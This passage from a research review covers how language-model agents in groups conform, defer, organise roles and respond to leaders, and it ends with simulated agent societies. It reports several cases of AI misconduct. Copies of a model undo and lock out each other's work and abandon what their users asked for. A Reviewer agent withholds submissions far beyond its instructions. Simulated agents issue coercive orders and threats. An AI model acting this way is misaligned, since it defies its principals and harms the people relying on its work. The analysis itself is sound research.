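Qu and colleagues conclude that models are easier to mislead than to correct. The difference is probably smaller than the table suggests, because the mixed peers already favoured the right answer, so unanimous support could add less. As the researchers point out, the questions a model first got wrong were also likely to be harder. Models also varied a great deal. When its peers unanimously disagreed with it, Qwen2.5 7B gave up 95.5% of its right answers and corrected 98.2% of its wrong ones, so it almost always followed them, whether they were right or wrong. Gemma 2 9B gave up 18.4% and corrected 5.0%.

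Models asked to reason step by step gave up 36.5% of their right answers when their peers unanimously disagreed, compared with 63.9% without that instruction. They were also less likely to accept a correction, perhaps because they could reread their earlier argument for the wrong answer.

Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, had one agent make a decision after reading answers and reasons from five peers, some of whom were instructed to argue for a wrong answer. Most models resisted one or two such peers, but their accuracy collapsed when there were three, a majority. When all five argued for the wrong answer, the accuracy of Gemma 3 12B fell below 10%.

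This kind of conformity can also affect values. De Marzo told Öz that groups of individually aligned agents can settle into stable, misaligned states through conformity alone. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) examines this danger. If that happens, there may be no single agent that led the others astray.

### Titles and expertise

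Qu and colleagues tested whether a title gives an agent extra influence by adding a label such as "team leader" or "research director" to one of the six peers. Among mixed peers, the label raised the share of right answers that models abandoned from 15.6% to 20.6% and slightly lowered the share of wrong answers they corrected, from 32.7% to 30.4%. Titles had far less effect than unanimity did.

In another test, the researchers gave titles to between one and five peers, with all the titled peers giving one answer and all the untitled peers giving another. Going from one titled peer to five made models about 30 percentage points more likely to switch to the titled peers' answer when it was right, and 28 points when it was wrong. But the number of peers giving that answer also rose from one to five, which may explain much of the effect. The clearer finding is that models did not follow titled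 peers much more readily when those peers were right.

The word "expert" had a larger effect in *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (Bajaj and Tiganj, 2026). The researchers gave four models yes-or-no questions with a note such as "I asked 9 domain experts", followed by the experts' unanimous answer. Other versions credited the same answer to friends or to other language models. In a second experiment, one human and one language model disagreed, and the researchers checked which of the two the tested model sided with when it changed its original answer.

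| Type of question | Gave the same wrong answer as nine experts | Gave the same wrong answer as nine language models | Switches that went to a human expert over a model | Switches that went to a friend over a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 36.5% | 16.0% | 91.2% | 39.8% |
| Reasoning | 39.0% | 15.5% | 94.7% | 37.9% |
| Ethics | 63.9% | 38.7% | 81.3% | 27.9% |

The models would have given some of these wrong answers anyway, since they got 10% to 12% of the reading questions wrong without any advice. Advice from nine language models raised that error rate by only a few percentage points, whereas advice from nine experts more than tripled it. Switches were also rare in the second experiment, where models changed their answers on about 7% of the reading questions when the human was an expert and 4% when the human was a friend.

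The second experiment comes closer to testing deference to a particular member, because neither side had a majority. One expert usually prevailed over one language model, but a friend usually did not, so being human was not enough. However, the prompt only labelled the person an expert and gave the models no evidence that the person knew anything.

### Allies, outsiders and model names

Members of a real group may also know which of them run on the same model. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, tested whether that matters. Twelve open-weight models answered questions after seeing seven peers give the same wrong answer. The prompt said that the peers belonged either to the model's own group or to another one. The groups were AI and human, two model families, or just blue and green.

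With no group labels, models switched to the wrong answer 13.3% of the time. The researchers then added an eighth voice that gave the right answer, and varied which group it came from. Averaged over all three kinds of group, models followed the wrong majority this often:

| Wrong majority | Nobody dissents | Dissenter from the model's own group | Dissenter from the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
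| The model's own group | 16.7% | 16.4% | 21.4% |
| The other group | 7.6% | 5.2% | 8.3% |

A dissenter from the same group as the majority made almost no difference. When an outsider gave the right answer, the model became more likely to follow its own group's wrong one. In Solomon Asch's experiments on people in the 1950s, one dissenter cut conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. The models' low starting rate of conformity leaves less room for improvement, but it doesn't explain why hearing the right answer sometimes made them do worse.

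Naming the majority's model family mostly made agents less likely to conform. Conformity fell to 6.9% when the prompt said that the majority giving the wrong answer were GPT models and the agent belonged to another family. It rose to 16.4% when the majority came from the agent's own family, but that increase was not statistically significant. Meaningless colour labels had an even larger effect than GPT's name. Conformity to a majority from the other colour was only 4.2%, so knowledge of other models' accuracy doesn't explain why agents discounted outsiders.

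Most of these differences became small when the agents reasoned step by step. A designer who wants agents to judge one another's answers on their merits could therefore start by letting them reason first and hiding the labels.

### Longer arguments and stronger models

An agent's messages can give it influence even if it has no title. Ko and colleagues had a single peer argue for a wrong answer at lengths from one sentence to three paragraphs. The agent making the decision generally became less accurate as the argument grew longer.

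This fits the babble hypothesis, but a three-paragraph argument can also contain more reasons than a single sentence, and those reasons, rather than the length, may have persuaded the agents. Writing an argument to appeal to credibility or logic could also make a wrong answer more persuasive, though this depended on the model and the task. Qu and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which models followed peers that sounded more confident.

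More capable models were better at misleading others. When three peers argued for a wrong answer, an agent running Qwen2.5 7B made more mistakes if those peers ran on Qwen2.5 14B than if they also ran on the 7B model. On several tasks, the 14B model also misled Qwen agents more than GPT-4o did, which may mean that models find arguments in a familiar style more convincing. The agents responded to the quality of an argument, which is usually a helpful sign of competence but can be exploited by a capable opponent.

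### Social pressure and right answers

In most of these experiments, one model faced scripted or coached peers, so influence ran in only one direction. El, Paeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physics of Agents*, simulated over 10,000 groups, usually of 32 agents, in which connected agents could influence each other. The agents answered two-choice mathematics questions or said whether they agreed with political statements. Each connection was friendly or unfriendly, and incoming messages were sorted in the prompt by connection type. In each of eight rounds, agents read their neighbours' latest answers, each with one supporting reason, and then answered again.

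El and colleagues adapted a model that physicists use for magnets. Agent *i*'s answer is *s*ᵢ, which is +1 or −1. The connection *J*ᵢⱼ is +1 between friendly agents, −1 between unfriendly ones and 0 if they don't communicate. Each agent also has its own leaning, *g*ᵢ. The total social pressure in the group is

E = −½ Σ *J*ᵢⱼ*s*ᵢ*s*ⱼ − Σ *g*ᵢ*s*ᵢ.

This is lowest when agents agree with their friends, disagree with unfriendly neighbours and follow their own leanings. An agent's next answer is +1 with probability

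P = 1 / (1 + exp(−*h*ᵢ)), where *h*ᵢ = *β* Σ *J*ᵢⱼ*s*ⱼ + *g*ᵢ.

Suppose *β* is 0.5 and an agent has no leaning of its own. Two friends answer +1, while a third friend and an unfriendly neighbour answer −1. The friends contribute 1 + 1 − 1, and the unfriendly neighbour contributes another 1 because the agent prefers to disagree with it. The total is 2, so *h* is 1 and the agent answers +1 with probability 73%. Agents therefore tend to move towards lower pressure but sometimes do the opposite.

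This model fitted the real agents well only after the researchers gave friendly and unfriendly connections separate strengths. Agents were drawn towards friendly neighbours much more strongly than they were pushed away from unfriendly ones, and in six of eight combinations of language model and question type, they were slightly drawn even to unfriendly neighbours. This helps explain why groups usually moved towards agreement. The revised model predicted agents' next answers with 75% to 86% accuracy, on a measure where always predicting no change scores 50%. It also worked on a group of 64 agents that mixed two newer language models, GPT-5.6-sol and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

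On the mathematics questions, agents with the right answer had the most influence, though the advantage was modest. According to the fitted strengths, a friendly neighbour with the right answer had 11% to 17% more influence than one with the wrong answer, depending on the model. Over the eight rounds, more groups went from a wrong majority to a right one than from a right majority to a wrong one.

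One likely reason is that it is easier to write a good argument for a right answer. The models may also have already leaned towards the right answers in a way that *g*ᵢ did not fully capture. The fit would then wrongly attribute changes to neighbours that agents would have made anyway. Asking the agents to answer again without reading any messages would help separate these explanations.

Either way, the extra influence came from the correct answer rather than from a particular agent, and an agent that switched from a correct answer to a wrong one lost it. Political statements had no correct answer, and on these, groups running three of the four models tended to drift towards the political right.

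### Generalists and specialists

If agents deferred to knowledge, specialists would lead discussions in their own field. In *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network*, Savcisens, Dies and colleagues (2026) came close to testing this with groups of 48 agents that judged medical statements, such as whether a drug treats asthma. Some groups contained only copies of Llama 3.1 8B. Others also included 14 related models with further training in fields such as medicine, chemistry and mathematics. Over ten rounds, agents saw how many of their neighbours believed each statement and those neighbours' role labels, but not their reasons.

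Giving random labels such as "clinical physician" to identical agents made them change their beliefs more often, though they frequently changed back. The labels had no significant effect on how much the groups came to agree, but most of these groups agreed completely from the start, so agreement had little room to increase. In groups with specialists, the share of agents holding the most common belief rose by 17 to 19 percentage points, from about 70%.

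The researchers measured an agent's influence by how far its neighbours moved in the same direction after its belief changed, minus how far randomly chosen agents moved. The subtraction removes drift that affects the whole group. They then estimated the share of variation in influence that came from lasting differences between agents. This share was very small in groups of copies. In groups with specialists, it was 5.75% when role labels were random and 2.95% when they matched the agents' training.

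Some agents had consistently more influence than others, but the difference was small, and Savcisens and colleagues do not claim to have found a fixed hierarchy. Accurate labels let neighbours recognise the medical models, so the difference should have grown if agents deferred to relevant expertise. The estimate fell instead, though perhaps only by chance. With random labels, agents could not tell who the specialists were, so the specialists' extra influence must have come from the beliefs they expressed and when they changed them.

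### Trusting the right member

Two experiments at Anthropic tested whether agents can give the right amount of weight to one source. The first used a hidden profile, a task in which the facts everyone knows favour the wrong option. Suppose four agents must choose between two job candidates. All four know that the first candidate has more experience, but only one knows that this candidate can't start for a year. The group will choose well only if that agent mentions the fact and the others let it outweigh what they already believe.

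Anthropic ran 400 of these discussions with each model. Groups of four Claude Mythos 5 agents chose the better option about 85% of the time, while groups running other Claude models did so 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. If four agents voted at random, the better option would get at least three votes in 31% of cases, so groups running most of the models did about as well as random voting, or worse.

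These results don't show whether the agent with the crucial fact failed to share it or the others read it and kept their original view. Only the second would be a failure to defer. Experimenters could tell which happened by having the program post the fact to the whole group, under the name of the agent that holds it.

The second experiment tested whether agents would stop trusting a bad source. A listener made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the listener. Because the scouts' reports overlapped, the lies eventually contradicted what the others said. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5 still chose the right route about 85% of the time, while the accuracy of Claude Sonnet models fell to 62%.

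Making an agent more trusting would help it in the hidden profile task but hurt it in the scout task. Mythos 5 did well at both, which suggests that it did more than follow a general rule about how much to trust others. Comparing each report with the majority is a good way to find the liar in the scout task, but in the hidden profile task the majority is wrong until it listens to the member with better information.

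### When deference follows competence

Agents are most likely to defer to competence when their context contains evidence of it, such as a reason they can check or a record of reports that proved false. Even then, the benefit depends on the model. It was small in *Physics of Agents*, and most of the Claude models failed the hidden-profile task. When agents see only answers and labels, they tend to go by how many peers agree, what titles those peers have and whether they belong to the same group, which can lead to wrong answers as well as right ones. A well-written argument is only partial evidence of competence, because a capable agent can also argue well for something false.

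None of these experiments produced a de facto leader. Most lasted only one question, and the agents exchanged opinions, not instructions. The experiments also did not test whether speaking first gives an agent an advantage, and Ko and colleagues shuffled the peers' answers to prevent one. A better test would let agents work together on several tasks until they relied on one member, then present a new wrong answer under either that member's name or another's. If more agents accepted it under the trusted name, they would be deferring to that member rather than to the argument or the majority.

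## Teams with work to do: self-organised, assigned and led

To finish a piece of work, the members of a team have to take different parts of the job and make those parts fit together, as well as agree. A designer can arrange this in advance, appoint a leader to arrange it, or leave it to the agents. Researchers have compared these options on report writing, mathematics problems and software development.

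### Choosing roles in turn

In *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, Victoria Dochkina gave teams of 4 to 256 agents more than 20,000 invented tasks, such as planning a company's move to a new security system. She compared four main protocols:

- Coordinator: one agent reads the task and gives every other agent a role. The others then work at the same time.
- Sequential: the agents work one after another in a fixed order. Each reads the finished work of those before it, then chooses a role or sits the task out.
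- Broadcast: all the agents announce the roles they intend to take, read one another's announcements, and then make their final choices at the same time.
- Shared: all the agents choose at once, knowing only which roles agents took in earlier tasks.

A separate language model scored each solution from 1 to 4 on accuracy, completeness, coherence and readiness for use. Quality is the total divided by 16, so the lowest possible quality is 0.25.

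| Protocol | Pilot: 8 agents, GPT-4.1-mini | Main test: 16 agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 0.724 | 0.875 |
| Coordinator | 0.640 | 0.767 |
| Broadcast | 0.510 | not reported |
| Shared | 0.503 | not reported |

The two protocols in which agents choose simultaneously did worst, as theories of symmetry breaking predict. Copies with the same information tend to pick the same role, and announcing their intentions doesn't help much if they all then reconsider at once. When agents work in turn, each has a different context. If the first has covered the legal risks, the second can see that and do something else.

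In the main test, the sequential teams beat the coordinated ones by about 1.7 points out of 16. The gaps were similar for teams running DeepSeek v3.2 (0.829 against 0.738) and GLM-5 (0.800 against 0.713). Dochkina takes this as evidence that agents should choose their own roles, but the protocols also differ in how much of the others' finished work an agent can build on. The last of 16 agents in a sequence can read 15 contributions, while a coordinator's workers all start together and can't read any of each other's finished work. The comparison didn't include agents that worked in a fixed order with roles assigned beforehand, which would help separate the two explanations. Working in turn is also slow, because every agent has to wait for the one before it.

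In another test, with eight agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.594 when agents chose their own roles and 0.574 with fixed roles, while GLM-5 scored 0.519 and 0.574 respectively. Dochkina concludes that only models above some level of capability can organise themselves, but the differences are small and only GLM-5 did worse without fixed roles. GLM-5 also did better under the sequential protocol than with a coordinator, as did the small GPT-4.1-mini. A fixed order may therefore help weaker models more than fixed roles do.

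### Five thousand role names

Eight agents in Dochkina's experiment came up with 5,006 different role names. These are closer to labels than to emergent roles, which have to last. Dochkina's index of role stability was close to zero because agents chose new roles for each task. Teams of 64 agents produced 5,010 names, so the count seems to depend little on team size. The count may also exaggerate how much the agents' work differed. A "security auditor" and a "security reviewer" would count as two roles even if both checked the same things.

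In a different set of experiments, reported stability rose from 0.750 with four agents to 0.906 with 64. The program kept a skill profile for each agent and assigned subtasks by competence, so some lasting specialisation was part of the design. The paper also gives almost the same figures, 75% and 91%, as the shares of roles that were unique, so it is unclear what the figures measure.

The evidence for hierarchy is thin as well. Dochkina measured its depth as the length of the longest chain of agents that depended on one another. The depth rose from 1 with four agents to 2 with 64, and from 1.22 on the simplest tasks to 1.56 on the hardest. But an agent can depend on another without taking orders from it, as when an analyst uses a researcher's figures.

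Abstention is a better sign of self-organisation, because an agent that abstains has responded to what the others have done. In one sequential experiment, 38 of the 60 agents that contributed nothing chose to withdraw. In the matching coordinator experiment, the coordinator excluded all 60 of the agents that contributed nothing. Claude agents abstained 8.6% of the time and GLM-5 agents 0.8%, which Dochkina interprets as a difference in how well they judge their own competence. But elsewhere in the paper, Dochkina describes weaker models as abstaining too much.

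Agents seem to be worse at deciding when others should stop. In *Tool-RoCo* (2025), a benchmark in which language models control cooperating robots, agents readily brought others into the task but rarely released them. A high self-organisation score did not always mean that the agents contributed much.

Language models produced all of Dochkina's quality scores, and no human evaluators checked them. These models may prefer longer answers, so if sequential teams wrote more because each agent could add to the existing text, some of their advantage could come from length.

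### A manager that can send work back

*Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand, 2026) came closer to testing authority by itself. Teams of a researcher, an analyst, a writer, a critic and a manager wrote business reports on 43 gaming laptops, using product listings and customer reviews. A flat team and a hierarchical team, with the same models in the same roles, each wrote one report per laptop. All the workers could read the accumulated work. The flat team's manager could only comment, while the hierarchical team's manager could reject work and order a revision, up to twice per report.

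Five language models judged the reports. They rated the flat teams' reports slightly more useful, at 4.72 out of 5 against 4.62 for the hierarchical teams (*p* = 0.009). They also rated them slightly clearer, though the clarity result depended on which judges were included. The hierarchical teams used 51.5% more tokens.

The manager's authority seems to have harmed reports only when the manager called for a revision. First drafts by writers in hierarchical teams were statistically indistinguishable from the flat teams' reports, and the 11 hierarchical reports that went through without a revision were no worse. Writers that did revise typically kept 88% of the draft and added qualifications, using words such as "may" and "could" about two more times per 1,000 words. Agachan and colleagues interpret this as compliance, in which the writer softened its claims because the manager had objected,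 without reconsidering the analysis.

Some of the added caution may have been justified, and people did not clearly prefer the flat reports. Two human raters compared 20 pairs, and one preferred the flat report in 14 of 20 cases and the other in 7 of 19. The managers also had almost no factual errors to catch, since 85 of the 86 reports gave every listed specification correctly. Agachan and colleagues suggest that a manager is worth adding when it can verify the work, which is plausible, but the managers had little chance to do so in their task.

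### A reviewer that withholds answers

The Reviewer studied by Yang and colleagues had a different power. It decided when its team could submit an answer to an outside evaluator, which knew the solution and gave a hint after each wrong answer. Without role instructions, the agents largely stopped dividing the work, but the team's first answer was no less accurate. With one model, gpt-oss-120b, it was right about five percentage points more often. The larger difference came after a wrong first answer, as these results for Gemma 4 on 1,600 competition problems show:

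| | With roles | Without roles |
|---|---|---|
| Answers submitted per problem first answered wrongly | 1.27 | 3.20 |
| Wrong first answers later corrected | 22.2% | 60.9% |
| Problems right in the end | 84.6% | 92.1% |

Much of the Reviewer's caution went beyond its instructions. They told it not to approve an answer right after a failure, but it still declined 75% of the time in later rounds, when it was free to approve. The third agent in the team without roles declined 4% of the time. The team with roles never submitted anything in 84 of the 316 runs it first got wrong, so it never received a hint in those runs.

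Roles did get the agents to do different parts of the work, and they reduced calls to the evaluator, which would be valuable if each check took a laboratory test or an hour of somebody's time. They may also have helped teams make slightly better use of each hint. When Yang and colleagues compared the teams after equal numbers of verdicts, those with roles had corrected 0.9 percentage points more of their wrong answers, a difference that could be due to chance. Fixing a scoring error raised it to 2.9 points, which was statistically significant, but the researchers planned this comparison only after the experiment.

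They also tried enforcing the division of labour by giving the Planner a message format with no place for an answer. This did not make teams more accurate overall, and between 8% and 17% of the runs never finished because agents kept breaking the format's rules.

### When a leader helps a team recover

Kwak (2026), in *Leadership as Coordination Control*, tested three styles of leadership from research on human teams. Three agents first answered a question separately. A controller outside the team then decided what they should do next:

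- The transactional controller checks each answer against a standard and either accepts it or asks for a revision. It stops once two of the three agents agree.
- The transformational controller announces a shared goal and gives each agent a different line of reasoning to explore.
- The situational controller reopens the discussion when the agents disagree, or when they agree but their reasons conflict. Otherwise it brings the discussion to a close.

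These leaders were sets of rules, so the experiment shows what leadership can do for a group but not whether an agent would take on the role of leader.

Kwak compared the styles by their behavioural signatures, which describe what happens to the team's first majority answer. Lock-in is the share of runs that end with that answer. Exploration is the share in which the controller tells an agent to try something new. Recovery is the probability that the final answer is right when the first majority was wrong, and breakage is the probability that it is wrong when the first majority was right. If the first majority is wrong in a share *w* of cases, the gain in accuracy over simply taking a vote is

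gain = *w* × recovery − (1 − *w*) × breakage.

Across three models and four kinds of task, the averages were:

| Condition | Recovery | Breakage |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion without a leader | 7.5% | 2.1% |
| Transactional | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Transformational | 10.6% | 4.1% |
| Situational | 14.0% | 4.1% |

Transactional leadership almost always kept the first majority's answer, so it added little to a simple vote while using more resources. Situational leadership corrected the most errors but also introduced some. With these averages, it corrects more errors than it introduces only if the first majority is wrong more than about 23% of the time, because 0.23 × 14.0% is roughly equal to 0.77 × 4.1%.

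Only two of the 36 combinations of style, model and task significantly improved on the vote. Both involved Llama 4 Scout judging social norms, where the first majority was right 43% of the time. Situational leadership raised accuracy to 51% and transformational leadership to 48%, while discussion without a leader left it at 43%.

Kwak argues that a leader helps when the first majority is often wrong, the agents are able to find the right answer, and they don't find it through ordinary discussion. Contested moral disputes from Reddit didn't meet the second condition. The site's users were so divided that even an ideal judge drawn from among them would have matched the most popular verdict only about 55% of the time. Difficult mathematics didn't meet the third, because agents tend to notice a wrong answer when they check each other's work. All three models did best on the mathematics problems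 in leaderless discussion. Gemma 4, for example, solved 94.4% of them without a leader and 85.6% with a situational leader.

The failures support this account better than the successes do, since only one model on one kind of task clearly benefited. Across 24 settings, situational leadership's advantage over leaderless discussion in recovery correlated at 0.79 with its advantage in accuracy. Part of that correlation is built in, because recovery is one of the two terms used to calculate the accuracy gain.

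Kwak also tested whether any intervention would have worked. A controller that chose at random from the same actions corrected 0.9% of wrong majorities, compared with 13.3% for situational leadership on the same questions. With Gemma 4, a language model free to coordinate the team in any way scored 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points below the vote on all four kinds of task. The benefit of situational leadership came from reopening the discussion at the right time.

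### Choosing a leader from the answers

A program can also pick a new leader for each question. Tastan, Horváth and Nandakumar (2025), in *Stochastic Self-Organization in Multi-Agent Systems*, had agents answer separately and then converted each answer into a list of numbers, **r**ₙ, that represents its meaning. An agent's estimated contribution is the similarity between its answer and the average of all the answers:

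*ψ*ₙ = cos(**r**ₙ, **r**_avg).

Agents with higher scores send their answers to agents with lower scores if the answers are similar enough. The agents then answer again, and the program recalculates the scores. The top scorer can become a hub that Tastan and colleagues describe as "akin to a spontaneously elected leader". However, the program selects the hub, without any agent voting or deciding whom to follow, and it can select a different agent in the next round.

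This method favours right answers if they resemble one another more than wrong answers do. Suppose each agent is right 40% of the time and otherwise gives one of six wrong answers, each with probability 10%. Two agents will agree on the right answer 16% of the time (0.4²) and on a wrong one 6% of the time (6 × 0.1²). But if the wrong answers are all the same, two agents will agree on that answer 36% of the time (0.6²), and the method will tend to put a mistaken agent in the lead. This is a real danger with copies of one model, which often share mistakes. A lone agent with a crucial fact would also score poorly, because its answer would be far from the average.

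The method helped small models most. With Qwen2.5 1.5B, average accuracy on seven benchmarks was 45.1%, compared with 41.2% for a single agent. With the 72B version, accuracy rose by 0.6 percentage points on one benchmark and fell by 0.4 on another. A team of four different models scored 66.1% on a set of algebra questions. This was higher than the 53.9% from picking one of them at random, but lower than the 76.4% that the best member scored by itself.

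Pappu, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together*, built mixed teams that beat their best members. During training, one member read records of the team's earlier discussions and proposed new roles and stages. The team tried them, and a program kept up to ten of the most useful strategies for later problems. On five mathematics and physics benchmarks, a team of three older models averaged 66.7%. Its best member scored 48.8% alone and 58.7% when given about as much computation as the team.

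In a second team, which trained on graduate-level science questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash noticed that discussion sometimes made the group lose good ideas. It proposed that "Agent 2" become an auditor and bring back any well-supported claim that the others had dropped. Agent 2 was also Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the records did not show which model each agent ran on. The auditor is a borderline case of an emergent role because no person invented it, but the agents that later performed it were following written instructions.

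Organisation helped most where agents could tell correct reasoning from incorrect reasoning. Across eight benchmarks, Pappu and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between how easily teams could do this and how much they outperformed their best member. The second team produced at least one correct solution for 87.9% of its test problems but chose a correct one for only 72.8%.

### Searching for flaws and building a game

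Anthropic ran larger teams for longer. In one experiment, 45 agents looked for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. They had identical prompts, a computer each and a shared forum. They reviewed one another's findings before a separate agent made the final decision. According to Anthropic, the 45 agents built their own tools and learned to specialise in particular kinds of flaw without being told to.

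This is one of the few reports of unassigned specialisation in a team doing useful work, but Anthropic gives no measurements of it. An agent that found one kind of flaw early might have kept looking for that kind even if it had been working alone. Running 45 agents without the forum, and recording which kinds of flaw each found over time, would show whether the group contributed to the specialisation.

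The team of agents running Claude Mythos Preview found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, or about 9.9 per million. Independent agents, each assigned a place to search, found 21 using 6.5 million, or about 3.2 per million. However, around half of the flaws the team found were outside the main directories where the independent agents had to look. Within those directories, both methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw, so much of the team's advantage may have come from its freedom to search where flaws were easy to find. The two methods found only 12 of the same flaws, so using both would find more than using either alone.

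Unlike finding flaws, which agents can do separately, building a game requires making parts that work together. Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours. One prompt told them to form teams, a second specified what kinds of teams to form, and a third made one agent the chief executive and told the others to take assignments from it. Anthropic found that the choice of prompt made little difference. All the games were bad, with confusing interfaces, and they ran too fast or too slowly for people to play.

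This is weak evidence against appointing a leader. A small benefit is hard to see when every result is poor. Anthropic's published measurements also average the three prompts together, and Anthropic doesn't report whether the other agents followed the chief executive's assignments. If the agents ignored these assignments, the experiment compared three teams that had no effective leader.

The underlying model mattered more. With 80 agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 code changes but merged few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, largely because agents stayed out of one another's files. This is a division of labour, but it avoids the problem of working together. Only Sonnet 5 both merged most of its changes and regularly worked on files that other agents had written.

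### A contest for control

Anthropic also tested what happens when agents' instructions conflict. Three copies of one model were each told to convert the same program into a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. The agents soon began undoing one another's work and locking one another out. In some runs one agent won by force, and in others all but one gave up.

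With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of the runs ended in a truce, though newer models did not always behave better. In several of these runs, the agents agreed to test which language made the program run fastest and to let the winner take over. The agents using Go and TypeScript lost to the one using Rust and gave up ownership of the code, abandoning what their users had asked for.

The group created a rule for deciding who was in charge, and the losers obeyed it. That is closer to an emergent hierarchy than anything in Dochkina's experiment, although the winner gained control of the code, not the other agents. The contest wasn't neutral, and an agent can gain more influence by choosing how a group will settle a dispute than by arguing well within it. In one run, the Rust agent reasoned that it would probably win a speed test and looked for measures that would seem fair to the others.

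### Why structure helps some teams and not others

Whether agents can see one another's work may matter more than who is in charge. Dochkina's sequential teams beat coordinated ones by 14%, but only the sequential agents could read one another's finished work on the task. In the experiment by Agachan and colleagues, both kinds of team could read finished work, and the flat teams scored about 2% higher on usefulness. The tasks and scoring differ too much for an exact comparison, but most of Dochkina's gap may have come from access to finished work, and little from the freedom to choose roles.

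The task determines whether another round of work will help. Yang's teams got new information from an outside evaluator when they submitted work, so a reviewer that delayed submission held them back. Kwak's agents could correct mathematical errors without a leader, because such errors can become obvious on a second look. The laptop reports had few checkable errors, and the managers' objections mostly produced more cautious wording. The task also affects how much coordination a team needs. Agents building a game needed more than agents searching for flaws, who could mostly ignore one another.

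Structure tends to help models that make many mistakes but can recognise a correction. Tastan's method helped small models most, and in Kwak's experiment only the weakest model benefited. Making many mistakes wasn't enough on its own, though. Gemma 4's first majority was wrong on 61% of the social questions, but situational leadership corrected only 4% of those errors. Greater capability doesn't guarantee better teamwork either, since Sonnet 5 shared code more than the more capable Mythos Preview did. A designer who changes the underlying model would therefore need to test the team's organisation again.

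## Open-ended societies of agents, simulated and public

The teams described so far all had a task to finish. In an open-ended society, agents get a world to act in or a site to post on, and they choose what to do there, sometimes for thousands of turns. No task determines their roles, but someone still designed the world or site, and many of its features can favour a particular role or agent.

### What designers put into a society

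Many of these simulations build on Generative Agents, which Joon Sung Park and colleagues published in 2023. Its characters lived in a small simulated town, where they planned their days, talked and organised group activities. As van Duijn and colleagues explain, each agent keeps a timestamped record of what it has perceived, done and thought. When the agent has to act, the program scores these memories and puts the best ones in its context:

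score = *α*_rec *R* + *α*_rel *L* + *α*_imp *I*.

*R* is how recent a memory is, *L* is how relevant it is to the current situation, *I* is how important it is, and the *α*s are weights. Every few simulated hours, the agent also writes down general conclusions from its recent memories.

Retrieval could turn a single event into a habit. Suppose all the weights are 1 and someone asks an agent to plan a picnic. Its memory of organising a party last week scores 0.3 + 0.9 + 0.8 = 2.0, while its memory of this morning's breakfast scores 0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.1. The party memory therefore enters the agent's context, and may make the agent more willing to organise again.

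Every prompt also contains the agent's persona (its name, age, traits and way of life), and van Duijn and colleagues warn that changing a single word can alter how the agent acts. In their teaching exercise, two baristas have matching personalities, but the program gives extra weight to one barista's bad memories, and their behaviour differs measurably as a result.

Project Sid, which the company Altera published in 2024, moved such societies into the video game Minecraft, with up to about 1,000 agents, and reported that agents took up specialised roles. Later projects have added scarcity, death, families, elections and objects that outlast the agents that made them.

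Designers may keep influencing a society after it starts. Early in *OpenLife*, agents mostly reacted to others and initiated little on their own, so the researchers changed the system.

### Notes that outlive their writers

In *TerraLingua* (2026), a simulation that Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin released in March, agents must find food to survive. Twenty agents start on a 50-by-50 grid with 50 units of energy each. An agent dies when its energy runs out or after 100 steps. It sees only what is nearby, and it can move, eat, broadcast a message, reproduce, and give energy to a neighbour or take it from one.

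Agents can also write artifacts, which are notes that stay on the grid for others to read, edit, carry off or destroy. An agent's own memory is one short text that it rewrites at each step, so notes are the main way to preserve anything longer.

All the agents run on the same DeepSeek model, but they start with different scores, between −1 and 1, for traits such as openness, conscientiousness and dominance. Offspring inherit their parent's scores with random changes.

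The researchers ran eight versions of this world five times each, for at most 3,000 steps. Six of them produced these averages:

| Version | Steps before the run ended | Notes per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: scarce food, minimal guidance | 1,671 | 5.31 |
| No guidance beyond the rules of the world | 1,590 | 2.33 |
| Prompt encourages creativity | 108 | 9.62 |
| Agents see the last 20 steps, not just one | 755 | 2.84 |
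| Plentiful food, and agents see the last 20 steps | 419 | 3.70 |
| Agents cannot read notes | 2,251 | 3.29 |

The prompt alone could determine whether a society survived. When it encouraged creativity, agents wrote notes and neglected to eat or reproduce, and the average run lasted little longer than one lifetime.

To find roles, the researchers had Claude models read and tag the agents' logs. According to their tags, groups divided work through messages and notes. In one community, agents wrote a guide that matched jobs to personalities. It recommended exploration for agents high in openness and safety for those high in neuroticism, and gave examples, such as one agent's "structured planning". The agents came up with this arrangement themselves, but based it on traits the designers had given them.

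In the version where agents could still write notes but no longer read them, the scores for division of labour (0.213) and collective memory (0.547) were the lowest of the eight versions. The division of labour score is an average count of tags, adjusted for community size. Agents also formed more communities, 16.6 on average, and these were more loosely connected.

The fall in collective memory is unsurprising, because the change removed the place where a group could store it. The result for division of labour is more informative, but it has at least two explanations. Agents may have needed shared plans to take different jobs, or they may have divided the work just as often without writing about it, so a model reading the logs would have missed it. Measuring what each agent did, such as how much time it spent exploring, would help distinguish these explanations.

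Some agents also tried to rule. Late in one run, an agent wrote a note called "command beacon", ordering everyone to report to a particular square and threatening those who refused. Declarations of independence followed in other notes, and the last note in the published series contained another threat, this time against anyone who collaborated without authorisation. The series spans 187 steps, and no agent lives longer than 100, so at least part of the dispute must have passed from one generation to the next. The notes don't show whether anyone went to the square, so whoever wrote the orders can only be called a would-be leader.

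Displays of dominance were most common in the version with plentiful food. The researchers conclude that abundance left agents free to defend territory instead of cooperating. But agents in that version could also see 20 steps of history, so they may have been better at recognising a neighbour that had taken energy from them before. The version with scarce food and the same 20-step history would be a fairer comparison than the standard version.

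### Authority in a simulated kin society

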